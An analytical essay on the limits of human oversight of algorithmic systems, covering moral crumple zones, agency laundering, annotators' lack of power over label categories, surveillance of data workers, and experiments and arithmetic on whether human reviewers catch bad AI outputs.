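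Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong, the first such arrest known in the United States. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and said that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. One could defend using such a system to generate leads only if detectives checked every lead thoroughly, so the people who adopted it had every reason to make sure that the checking was good.

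### The moral crumple zone

Green mostly discusses how a reviewer helps a system get adopted. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to the reviewer after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

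One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009 with 228 people aboard. The plane was an Airbus A330, in which the pilots' controls send signals to a computer that moves the parts that steer the plane. In its normal mode, the computer blocks any manoeuvre that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings stop producing enough lift.

1. About an hour and a half into the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without that measurement, so it handed control to the pilots, in a mode without stall protection.
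2. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. The plane began to stall. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose.
3. The other pilot tried to take over. The controls let only one pilot fly at a time, and neither could feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back.
4. The wings met the air at such a steep angle (it reached 41 degrees) that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so that the right action set off the alarm.
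5. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, the plane hit the Atlantic. Everyone aboard died.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the system's feedback to the pilots, the pilots' training and their responses. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

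The rules for approving autopilots also put the blame on the pilot. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. They certify it as a piece of software, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. When Airbus introduced its first airliner of this kind in the 1980s, an aviation expert promised that it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Yet American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft.

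Elish says the pilots of Flight 447 should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But she objects that public attention focused only on them, even though the designers, the airline and the regulators also shaped what happened. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Not every accident ends this way. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The *New York Times* reported a "computer mistake", and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when others had already traced the fault, and that the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. So adding warnings and an override button to improve oversight also makes a reviewer a more plausible culprit, even if she can't use them well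 enough to prevent the harm.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Video showed the safety driver glancing down just before the impact, and the city's police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled a system that might have braked automatically. The driver was inattentive, but she had not decided that the car would rely on her to brake.

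### Who avoids having to explain

The term "moral crumple zone" describes where blame lands, while *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, is about the person who avoids it. They imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish an unpopular subject and has the authority to do so, but doesn't want its supporters to be angry with her. She gives the decision to a committee she knows will abolish it, and when the supporters complain, she tells them the committee decided.

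On their definition, someone launders her agency (her role as the one who acted) if five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some area.
2. She ensures that a process, person or other entity has a causal role in it.
3. She presents this go-between as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so she obscures how far she herself caused the results.
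5. As a result she fails to account adequately for things she is responsible for.

Most of their examples have software as the go-between, but the definition also fits a human reviewer. Suppose a welfare office tells a woman that a trained caseworker examined her claim and stopped her payments, while its own quota allows two minutes per file. When she asks for reasons, the caseworker will cite her three changes of address. She won't hear from the manager who decided that changes of address should count as suspicious, so she can't question the person whose reasons she needs to know. This wrong differs from misplaced blame because it can occur even when the decision was correct and nobody is angry with the caseworker.

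Rubel and colleagues do not condemn all delegation. If the chair appoints a committee because she believes departments should be democratic, she has to explain only that appointment, even if she can guess how the committee will vote. Similarly, a welfare office could tell claimants which rules its managers chose and give caseworkers the time and freedom to decide the rest.

Humanwashing comes earlier, during sales and persuasion. The term is modeled on greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and leaves out the rest of its record. A description can mislead a buyer before there has been an accident or even a decision. Wilson and colleagues, who make the comparison, advise anyone who reads that a decision system has a human in the loop to ask what effect the person has and whether any work demonstrates it. If the person has no evident effect, they say, the phrase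 is probably humanwashing. This test is a good way to find unsupported claims, but some of those claims may be true. A hospital that never studied its nurses' overrides would fail it even if a nurse like Hart had saved a patient by overriding the system.

An organization may also deceive itself about who decides. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person officially supervises an AI system but cannot in practice judge cases independently. Reviewers may lack sufficient time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. The records look the same whether or not the reviewer exercised independent judgment, so managers who see a signature on every case may sincerely believe that someone is in control.

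This concept adds a way to check whether oversight is real. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors to see how many reviewers catch, measuring how long they spend on each case, and finding out whether they were ever able to change an outcome. They warn against relying on approval rates, since reviewers may approve nearly everything either because the model is excellent or because they have stopped reading. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is.

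In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, a post presenting his 2025 *Locus* magazine column, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow also asks who controls the work. He defines a centaur as a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur as a machine that uses a person as its assistant. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes his later book's sharper definition, in which the human is "conscripted" into the role.

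Doctorow's example is a newspaper supplement of summer recommendations that Hearst published in 2025. Its reading list was full of books that a chatbot had made up. One freelance writer had produced almost all of the supplement's 64 pages. Jason Koebler, a journalist who had compiled similar lists as an intern, recalled working in a team of three, with an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to be the human in the loop, on a schedule that ruled out doing it well, and that he "was being paid to take the blame".

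For contrast, he describes using an AI transcription program to find a quotation in 30 hours of podcasts, then checking it against the recording. Like the freelancer, he had to check a machine's output, but he had chosen the tool, the task and the pace, and could have stopped using the program if it didn't help.

### Does anybody intend it?

The freelancer's case also shows how hard it is to establish the concealment claim. Doctorow admits that nobody knows whether the writer's boss told him to use AI. The publisher might have set an impossible workload because it wanted someone to blame, or because it merely wanted a cheap supplement and didn't much care what was in it. In his Pluralistic post *AI's "human in the loop" isn't* (2024), Doctorow borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets the people who made a decision escape responsibility for it.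 He asks whether governments under pressure to cut costs might want reviewers for this purpose. The question is fair, but he offers no evidence about any particular government's motives.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, is equally severe but rejects the idea of a plot, at least by lawmakers. The GDPR allows companies to avoid some consumer protections by setting up a human review department, but he thinks the drafters were trying to protect people. He is more suspicious of the companies, which he expects to give reviewers as little power as possible. His example is content moderation on social networks. The AI system decides which posts look suspicious, which of those to remove at once, and which to send to a moderator, who then ticks boxes that correspond to the company's policies.

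Several people can together hide who made a decision without any of them intending to. A legislator requires human review in good faith, a company complies as cheaply as it can, and after an accident a vendor points to the reviewer. The Austrian employment service and the Detroit vendors used human review to deflect criticism they already faced, but that doesn't show that anyone created the reviewers' jobs for that purpose.

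Better evidence would distinguish concealment from cost-cutting. Unless the law requires human reviewers, an organisation that only wants to save money should willingly drop those who correct nothing. An organisation that uses reviewers as cover would keep paying them and resist attempts to measure what they do.

For many purposes, critics don't need to prove intent. Facebook's advertising system once let journalists target a category of users called "Jew hater", which an algorithm had generated from user profiles. Facebook's chief operating officer said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues believe her, but argue that Facebook laundered its agency whether it knew of the problem or was merely negligent, because it owed people an explanation of why it had built a system with so little supervision. A welfare office whose managers never thought about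 the effect of their quota would also owe claimants an explanation.

### Bad practice or a bad principle

Defenders can reply that these criticisms all concern bad review. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions without which they say oversight fails, and these cover most of what critics say reviewers lack. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that review can become "procedural theater". To prevent this, Spatola recommends that agencies check whether staff can scrutinise outputs under real time pressure, test whether they still notice failures after long exposure to a system, and make sure that overrides work in practice.

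Human review does work in some cases. Pluralistic gives an example from the Internet Archive, which is scanning a large collection of journals on microfiche. An AI system marks the first, last and index pages of each journal, and a human operator checks that it found the right ones. Errors are easy to see and do little harm if missed, and a job that might have taken years goes much faster. This is also a counterexample to Clyde's argument that a company with enough people to review every decision properly wouldn't need the machine, because checking a page number takes far less time than finding the page. The argument may still hold for decisions such as whether a parent has neglected a child, where a proper check may take as long as investigating the family from scratch.

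Green accepts that better design could improve review, but doubts it can solve the problem. He repeats Bainbridge's point about asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do. He also thinks the policies contradict themselves by requiring both consistent rules and individual discretion. This second argument is weaker, because judges have always had to combine rules with discretion, and although they do it imperfectly, the task isn't incoherent.

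Defenders who blame the failures of human review on bad practice need to say in advance what adequate review looks like and how an outsider could recognise it. Otherwise they could explain every failure as poor implementation, and no failure could count against the principle. Better review would also do much more to answer the claim that human review fails than to address the concern about accountability. Green argues that even reliable reviewers would draw attention away from the officials who chose the algorithm.

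### If the reviewer goes

This doesn't mean that organisations should remove the reviewer. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied to Doctorow that humans were wildly imperfect before AI as well. An imperfect reviewer may still be better than none, as it was for Hart's patient. In other settings, people might do better if the reviewer couldn't override the system, since Green cites evidence that American judges often use this power to detain defendants whom a risk assessment would have released.

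Removing the reviewer wouldn't make it clear who decides, either. No person approved Facebook's advertising categories, and the algorithm shielded the company from its critics instead. A welfare office without caseworkers could tell claimants that the computer had stopped their payments, and they would be no closer to finding the manager who wrote the rule.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that any human oversight works, before using it. He does not want governments to abandon human oversight and rely on algorithms alone. The same reasoning suggests that the judges in *Loomis* could have asked whether they would have allowed COMPAS if nobody were checking its scores. If not, they needed evidence that trial judges could catch its mistakes before relying on those judges to make it safe.

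## The case that annotators correct models without power over them

Critics of annotation accept that labels shape a model more deeply than a reviewer's overrides do, but argue that the labels mostly record the requester's judgment, which annotators have learned to reproduce. If they are right, even an annotator who corrects a model a thousand times a day is mostly applying someone else's categories.

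The critique draws heavily on fieldwork by Milagros Miceli and her colleagues. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (*Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, 2020) studied two companies that annotate images for clients. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at $1.70 an hour, then the Argentine minimum wage. The one in Sofia gave work to about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, and usually paid per picture. The team spent several weeks at the two companies in 2019. They held 24 interviews, some with managers of other annotation firms and with staff at a Berlin company that buys annotated images.

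Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires, which they call Alamo, and three platforms that offer online tasks to people in Venezuela. They collected 210 instruction documents, held 55 interviews, and signed up to do tasks themselves. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the mixture of language, habits and objects through which power works. In annotation, it covers the instructions, the workers' need for money, and the software that counts their mistakes.

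The two studies aren't independent. Alamo is almost certainly the Buenos Aires firm from the first study, since several interviewees appear in both under the same code names. Miceli and colleagues chose firms that hire vulnerable people partly because they expected tensions over power to be easier to see there, and partly because those firms were the most willing to let them in. Miceli and Posada found Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord groups, then through those workers' contacts, so they probably missed workers who keep to themselves. Neither study covers annotators in Africa, where much of the work has gone, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025). The fieldwork can show how requesters control labels at particular firms, but not how many firms work this way.

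### Lists of permitted answers

The instruction documents are the best evidence in these studies, because a written list of permitted answers does not depend on anyone's memory. Miceli and Posada's collection includes these tasks:

| Task | Permitted answers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name the race of a person in a photograph | White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, Ambiguous | The categories made little sense to many Latin American workers |
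| Mark the sex of a face inside a box | Male, Female, Other | "Other" meant that the box contained no face |
| Say whether a text contains hate speech | Hate speech, None | The definition relied on attributes protected under US law, which leave out economic class |
| Label people in street scenes | "Pedestrian" and, after an update, "pedestrian lying down" | The first version mentioned people sitting on the ground but not people lying there |

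Gonzalo, one of the Venezuelan workers, said the requesters of a hate speech task would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If his reading differed from theirs, they would mark his work as wrong. In another task, workers had to judge whether images were racist. One image showed cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside an oven, and the requester had told workers not to treat content of that kind as racist. An annotator who recognised the antisemitism could report it only by giving an answer the requester would count as an error.

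Some definitions follow from what the requester sells. A large social media company asked annotators whether posts were "building awareness", which it defined as awareness of a brand, product or other object. A post that praised a restaurant's karaoke and food counted, but one that only mentioned eating there did not, and neither did personal or political posts. A company that sells advertising might reasonably want to know this, but an annotator who thinks a post about an election builds awareness has misunderstood the task.

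Miceli and Posada also infer from the wording of the documents that requesters use US legal categories to reduce their legal risk, at the expense of groups that face discrimination elsewhere. This is plausible, but a requester in California might also use the categories she grew up with, without thinking about the law.

Annotators usually choose from a drop-down menu of the requester's labels. On the three Venezuelan platforms, they could neither add nor suggest labels. At Alamo, some software let the person in charge of a project give workers permission to add labels, but the researchers saw annotators help create the categories only once.

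### One face, from client to quality check

One project in Sofia supplied data for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. The client, a local computer vision company, emailed short instructions. Annotators had to draw a box around every face and choose a sex, an age group and an ethnicity. The options for ethnicity were "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". That list has no obvious place for most people from the Middle East, where nearly all the firm's annotators came from.

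The founder of the annotation firm, whom the researchers call Eva, dealt with the client and passed on its instructions. Ali, an annotator who also managed the project, explained them to the other annotators. Suppose a photograph showed a woman from Damascus in her mid-sixties. The annotator would draw the box, select "female", and then have to choose between "woman" and "old woman", with the dividing line at 65.

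When Miceli and colleagues asked how anyone could tell a person's age from a picture, Ali zoomed in on a face, pointed to the skin around the eyes and said that everything was clear. He also misremembered one of the age limits. For ethnicity, the annotator might choose "Caucasian" because no other option was closer. Ali would check the box, Eva would make the final check, and the client would receive the picture labeled as an old Caucasian woman. The researchers found no record of who made such decisions or why, so the client's engineers could not learn later that anyone had hesitated.

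The annotator could instead have asked which label to use. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that when she cannot answer such a question, she asks the team leader, who asks the quality assurance department, which asks the contact person at the client. She confirmed that the client has the final say, so the route, though long, leads to someone who can answer.

An objection to the list itself would have to take the same route, but people along the way have reasons to stop it. Eva knew the face project was controversial and thought it important to raise moral questions about such work, but she expected clients would not want to spend time or money on them. Anna, an intern assessing the firm's social impact, thought clients would prefer a supplier that "doesn't ask too many questions". At Alamo, according to Miceli and Posada, workers' concerns went through the management hierarchy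 and hardly ever reached requesters.

Workers' objections on the Venezuelan platforms usually get no further than the screen. Juan, whose platform had banned him without giving a reason, said he could have asked about it in the chat channel the platform managed, "but if you ask anything, you get banned". This is only one side of the dispute, but workers who believe that questions lead to bans would keep quiet even if the platform seldom banned anyone for asking.

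In the Sofia project, nobody seems to have objected. Ali said that no one had asked him any questions about it. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose categories that other people come to see as natural. The annotators took the labels to be self-evident and assumed that the client knew best. This explanation may be right, but several annotators spoke limited English, and some answered through a colleague who translated. People in that position might keep their doubts to themselves, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believed.

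The one project in which annotators made the categories is hard to interpret for a different reason. A large local corporation wanted the vehicles at a petrol station counted and classified, and let the Buenos Aires team choose the classes. The team agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then argued over whether an SUV is a car and whether an ambulance needs its own class. Nati, a quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. Miceli and colleagues conclude that the client's authority shaped the labels even when the client gave no orders. But the corporation had given the same task to rival firms and planned to hire the best, so the team may have been guessing in order to win the contract, as an architect in a design competition would.

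### Power and annotator bias

Miceli and her co-authors describe bad labels as a problem of power because the most doubtful judgments in their cases came before any annotator saw a picture. Other researchers have often blamed prejudiced or careless annotators, which suggests choosing annotators better, training them, or correcting their answers statistically. But if a requester replaced everyone on the Sofia project with unprejudiced people, the form would still offer seven ethnicities for the woman from Damascus.

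The usual quality checks also make it hard to tell bias from disagreement. Miceli and Posada describe three checks that the Venezuelan platforms' algorithms perform. The algorithms show a worker the same item again after some time and treat a different answer as spam. They include items with gold labels. They also compare workers' answers and treat the most common one as correct.

These checks can catch people who click at random but can't detect a bad category. Workers noticed the third check and wrote each other guides on staying with the majority. Close agreement among annotators may therefore show only that many of them read the same guide, though engineers often take it as a sign of good data.

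The requesters' idea of quality has the same problem. Dean, an engineer at a computer vision company in Germany, told the researchers that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines". He is right for many purposes, but under that definition Gonzalo's reading of an anti-Latino sentence and the judgment of anyone who labels the oven cartoon racist are both noise.

Attempts to "debias" annotators may screen out the people who noticed a fault in the instructions if engineers measure bias by how far an annotator departs from the gold labels. The remaining annotators will agree with each other more, and the data will look cleaner. Engineers could sensibly start by examining the instructions and having people from the affected groups label some of the same items without seeing the instructions.

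Annotators can still introduce bias of their own. The client in Sofia also wanted five freely chosen keywords for every picture, and the annotator who chose them found most of them "pretty obvious". Her prejudices, if she had any, could have influenced those keywords, however good the client's lists were. Miceli and colleagues claim only that power relations are as problematic as individual subjectivity.

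Neither study tested how the instructions affected the data. That would require giving similar annotators the same pictures with different instructions, training a model on each set of labels, and comparing the results. So the fieldwork provides much stronger evidence that requesters decide what the labels mean than that this makes the models worse.

### What it costs to disagree

An annotator who could easily find other work might refuse a task or argue with a requester, but Alamo's hiring policy makes such people rare. Natalia, a project manager, said that if a candidate seems likely to find a job elsewhere, the firm prefers to hire someone else. The policy is part of Alamo's social mission, and its employees appreciated it. Nati, the quality analyst, said that she now had "a desk, a future" after losing her previous job at a time when her mother was also out of work.

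In Venezuela the alternatives were worse. Miceli and Posada report that their interviewees earned about $20 a week on average, and that the national minimum wage was about $1 a month in March 2021. One worker, Olivia, had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and had no other income, so losing access to her platform would have threatened her life. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned between $5 and $12, and workers they banned before then lost the money. Some instructions included warnings such as "low quality responses will be banned and not paid".

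Requesters rarely face anything similar. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of requesters, notes that they arguably have the most influence on task platforms because workers depend on them for employment and the platforms depend on them for profits.

Confidentiality agreements make it harder for workers to object, because a worker who cannot show the instructions to outsiders cannot easily find out whether a doubt is reasonable. They also restrict what managers can explain. One project at Alamo required workers to photograph their own identity documents and those of relatives to train a system that detects fakes. Some workers were uneasy, and a manager had to persuade them that the client would not misuse the pictures. The manager could not reveal much about the client's plans because the firm had signed a confidentiality agreement. The researchers had to sign one too, and a client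 whose project involved pictures of damaged cars did not let them publish its labels.

### Annotators in the United States

Low pay may limit annotators' freedom to disagree even in a rich country. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Survey respondents reported median pay of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter received public assistance.

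According to the report's summary, 87% regularly receive tasks for which they are not adequately trained, but that figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never". About 46% said it happened at least several times a week, and another 37% said it happened sometimes, meaning at least once a month. Even 46% is high, and it matters for the argument about control because an annotator who doesn't know how to do a task is in a poor position to criticise its instructions.

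Only 14% of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. Time limits also leave little room for careful judgment. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters for Google products, described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for any extra time.

Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic, said supervisors told raters to ask Google's model, Gemini, when they did not know something. A rater who checks a model by asking that same model adds very little independent correction.

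Subcontracting also separates annotators from the people who could change a task. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, links Google and Microsoft to 15 data work vendors each. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. A rater employed by a staffing firm may therefore have to get an objection past both that firm and GlobalLogic before anyone at Google hears it.

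The union tested the survey on its own members, then posted it on social media and passed it around worker networks. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". Workers with complaints had more reason to respond than contented ones. The respondents also included content moderators and technical writers, whose work differs from rating chatbot answers. The percentages describe these 160 people and should not be read as estimates for all US annotators. Individual reports of time limits and suspensions are more useful, because a practice can be a problem even if only some vendors follow it.

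### The complaints about Outlier

Some platforms may also watch annotators closely as they work. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against the US company Scale AI over Outlier, its platform for training AI models. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 "freelance" workers and that its customers include Meta, OpenAI and Google. It alleges that Scale violates EU data protection law by collecting huge amounts of personal data about these workers and making them pass an invasive biometric check before they can earn money.

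Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises a Reuters report. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people while they work, and that the recording includes keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the company said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of November 3, no regulator had established any wrongdoing.

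A platform has legitimate reasons to check who is working and how. A requester that pays for a biologist's judgment doesn't want her to lend her account to someone else or paste in a chatbot's answers. Scale's reply about consent is less convincing as an answer to critics of annotation, who argue that people who need the money will agree to almost anything. It is up to regulators to decide whether such consent is valid under EU law.

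Even if every allegation is true, the complaints are about privacy and don't show that monitoring changed anybody's labels. It is reasonable to suspect that it would, because someone who knows that a company can replay her session may hesitate to stop and think about a question, let alone depart from the expected answer. But noyb chose these cases to bring legal complaints, and five complaints cannot show how monitoring affects 900,000 people.

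### Flexibility, expertise and common instructions

Many annotators like the work. Respondents to the US survey valued working from home and setting their own hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. About a third reported a disability, and some could not easily do other work because of illness, disability or the need to care for relatives. Critics who describe annotation only as exploitation leave out why people choose it. But people who cannot commute or work fixed hours would struggle to replace a job that suits them, so the flexibility that benefits them also gives them a reason not to argue. It lets them choose when they work but gives them no influence over what the labels mean.

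A second reply is that the picture of annotators as poor and easily replaceable is out of date. Requesters now recruit people with advanced degrees for part of the work, and some pay them well. Two respondents to the US survey reported hourly wages so far above the rest that the report left those wages out of the median. Experts are harder to replace, so they should find it easier to object. Their tasks can also leave more room for judgment. A specialist who writes an example answer for a chatbot to learn from decides much more than someone who picks a race from a menu of six.

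The experts whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed in 2025 had gained less influence than this suggests. One worker with a PhD said the company looked for biology experts but gave them the same work as everyone else, except for one task. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier said a non-specialist had marked down one of their answers. Workers could appeal, but managers often advised them to raise their average by completing more tasks. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters of its Gemini model to skip questions outside their expertise. It then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

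A degree does not always make someone financially independent either. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that an advertisement for Outlier attracted John, from Brighton in England, because he wanted extra money before starting a PhD in literature.

These experiences come from a few people, several of whom took part in a study that a union ran, and experts who are happy with their contracts had little reason to volunteer. A doctor hired directly by an AI company to write its medical standards may have real influence over the design. The interviews show only that companies can buy expertise without giving the expert any say over the task.

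The third reply is that consistent labels need common instructions. Trainers at one of the Venezuelan platforms told a worker named Cecilia to think like a machine, because if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might learn to treat it as one and cause an accident. When annotators follow their own ideas of what counts as a police car or a pedestrian, a model trained on their labels will learn neither category well. Annotators in both firms that Miceli and colleagues studied found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer classes, and the petrol station team felt uneasy without them. The researchers accept that standardisation is not harmful in itself, but object to standards that serve only profit.

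Annotators working from common instructions must all use the same list at the same time, but the requester doesn't have to write it alone. Alamo's largest client drafted instructions with the firm's managers and team leaders. Clickrating, a Venezuelan platform, let workers comment on the outputs they rated. Requesters told Miceli and Posada that they got better data from outsourcing firms than from platforms, partly because direct contact with project managers let them use feedback.

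These arrangements still gave ordinary annotators little influence over the categories, and there are practical reasons for that. Changing a category can mean relabelling all the earlier data, and many objections from a large workforce will be mistaken.

Requesters do sometimes correct their own label lists. One added the label for pedestrians lying down, though it is unclear who noticed that it was missing. An annotator looking at a picture of a man asleep on the pavement could easily have noticed, but her platform gave her no way to suggest the label.

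## Do reviewers catch and overturn bad outputs?

Unlike most annotators, a reviewer can usually reject a bad output without anyone having to change the system. The value of this power depends on how often reviewers use it and how often they are right to do so.

Reviewers let errors through for two main reasons. The first is a failure of attention, where the reviewer doesn't notice the error. The second is a failure of authority, where she notices it but cannot overturn the output, or would face consequences too severe to risk. Most experiments can detect only failures of attention, since their participants are free to give any answer.

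### Doctors and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, and the rest ranged from junior doctors to heads of department. Each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that, and none for the last ten.

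Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call requiring an answer first "cognitive forcing". It is meant to counter automation bias by making people form their own judgment.

Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, but only 58% of the last ten. The AI was wrong every time in the last round and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer overturned a bad recommendation. Participants therefore overturned 58% of the bad recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The participants who answered on their own first did not get worse over the four rounds. After the first round, the AI's advice made people less accurate.

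Cognitive forcing, which required doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, did not help. In the last round, 52% of their final answers were correct, against 65% for doctors who saw the advice first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants' ratings showed that doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that when doctors disagreed with the AI, some may have concluded that their own judgment was getting worse.

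Only 12.5% of participants reported afterwards that the malfunctioning AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Many had therefore rejected individual recommendations without suspecting a general fault. This is a serious limitation, because a doctor who doesn't recognise the fault can correct individual diagnoses but won't know to get the AI switched off for everybody.

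The experiment's artificial conditions made errors easier to catch in some ways and harder in others. The AI failed faster and more completely than a real one probably would, and in the last round the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so participants had more to notice than they might in a clinic. They were also free of the tiredness and time pressure of a hospital shift. But they had no patient to examine, so they couldn't see a clue like the catheter that made Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, distrust the sepsis alert.

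### What an override rate can hide

Most organisations don't know which of their system's outputs are wrong, but they can easily count how many their reviewers overturn. A low count is ambiguous for the reason Kasneci and Kasneci give about approval rates, and simple arithmetic shows how many wrong outputs reviewers can miss even when the count is low.

Suppose a welfare office's software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 18% of the errors, or 9 decisions. She also wrongly overturns 1% of the 950 correct decisions, or about 10. After paying for 1,000 reviews, the office still has about 50 wrong decisions, though some of them now affect different people.

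To see when review helps, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she spoils. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*).

This is lower than *e* only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 5% of decisions are wrong, (1 − *e*)/*e* is 19, so the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is 18 times as likely, which is just below that threshold.

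Changing the numbers gives very different results:

| Wrong decisions before review | Share of errors caught | Share of correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions after review | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 1% | about 50 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 18% | 0.2% | 43 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 58% | 1% | about 30 | 3.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 1% | 172 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 18 | 1.2% |

A reviewer who catches 18% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions removes 28 errors from a bad system but nearly doubles the errors of an excellent one. An override rate of about 1% can accompany either a fall from 50 errors to 43 or a rise from 10 to 18. An office that knows only the override rate can't tell whether review is reducing errors or adding them. To find out, it would need to determine the right answer for a sample of cases, including some that the reviewer approved.

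These sums count all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. If the 9 errors the reviewer corrected would have left families without rent money, and the 10 she introduced each delayed a payment by a week, she has done a good job. The sums also depend on her working the same way however accurate the system is, but people may check more carefully once they have seen a few errors.

Oversight policies give much more attention to people accepting bad advice than to people rejecting good advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. The heart-sound participants also lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice. In the first round, the AI was right 90% of the time and they were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of its recommendations.

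### When people and AI do better together

The arithmetic helps explain the results of an older and larger body of experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

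The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI made them better still (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, involving them made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate at both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
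|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. In the welfare office, such people would catch many errors and overturn few correct decisions.

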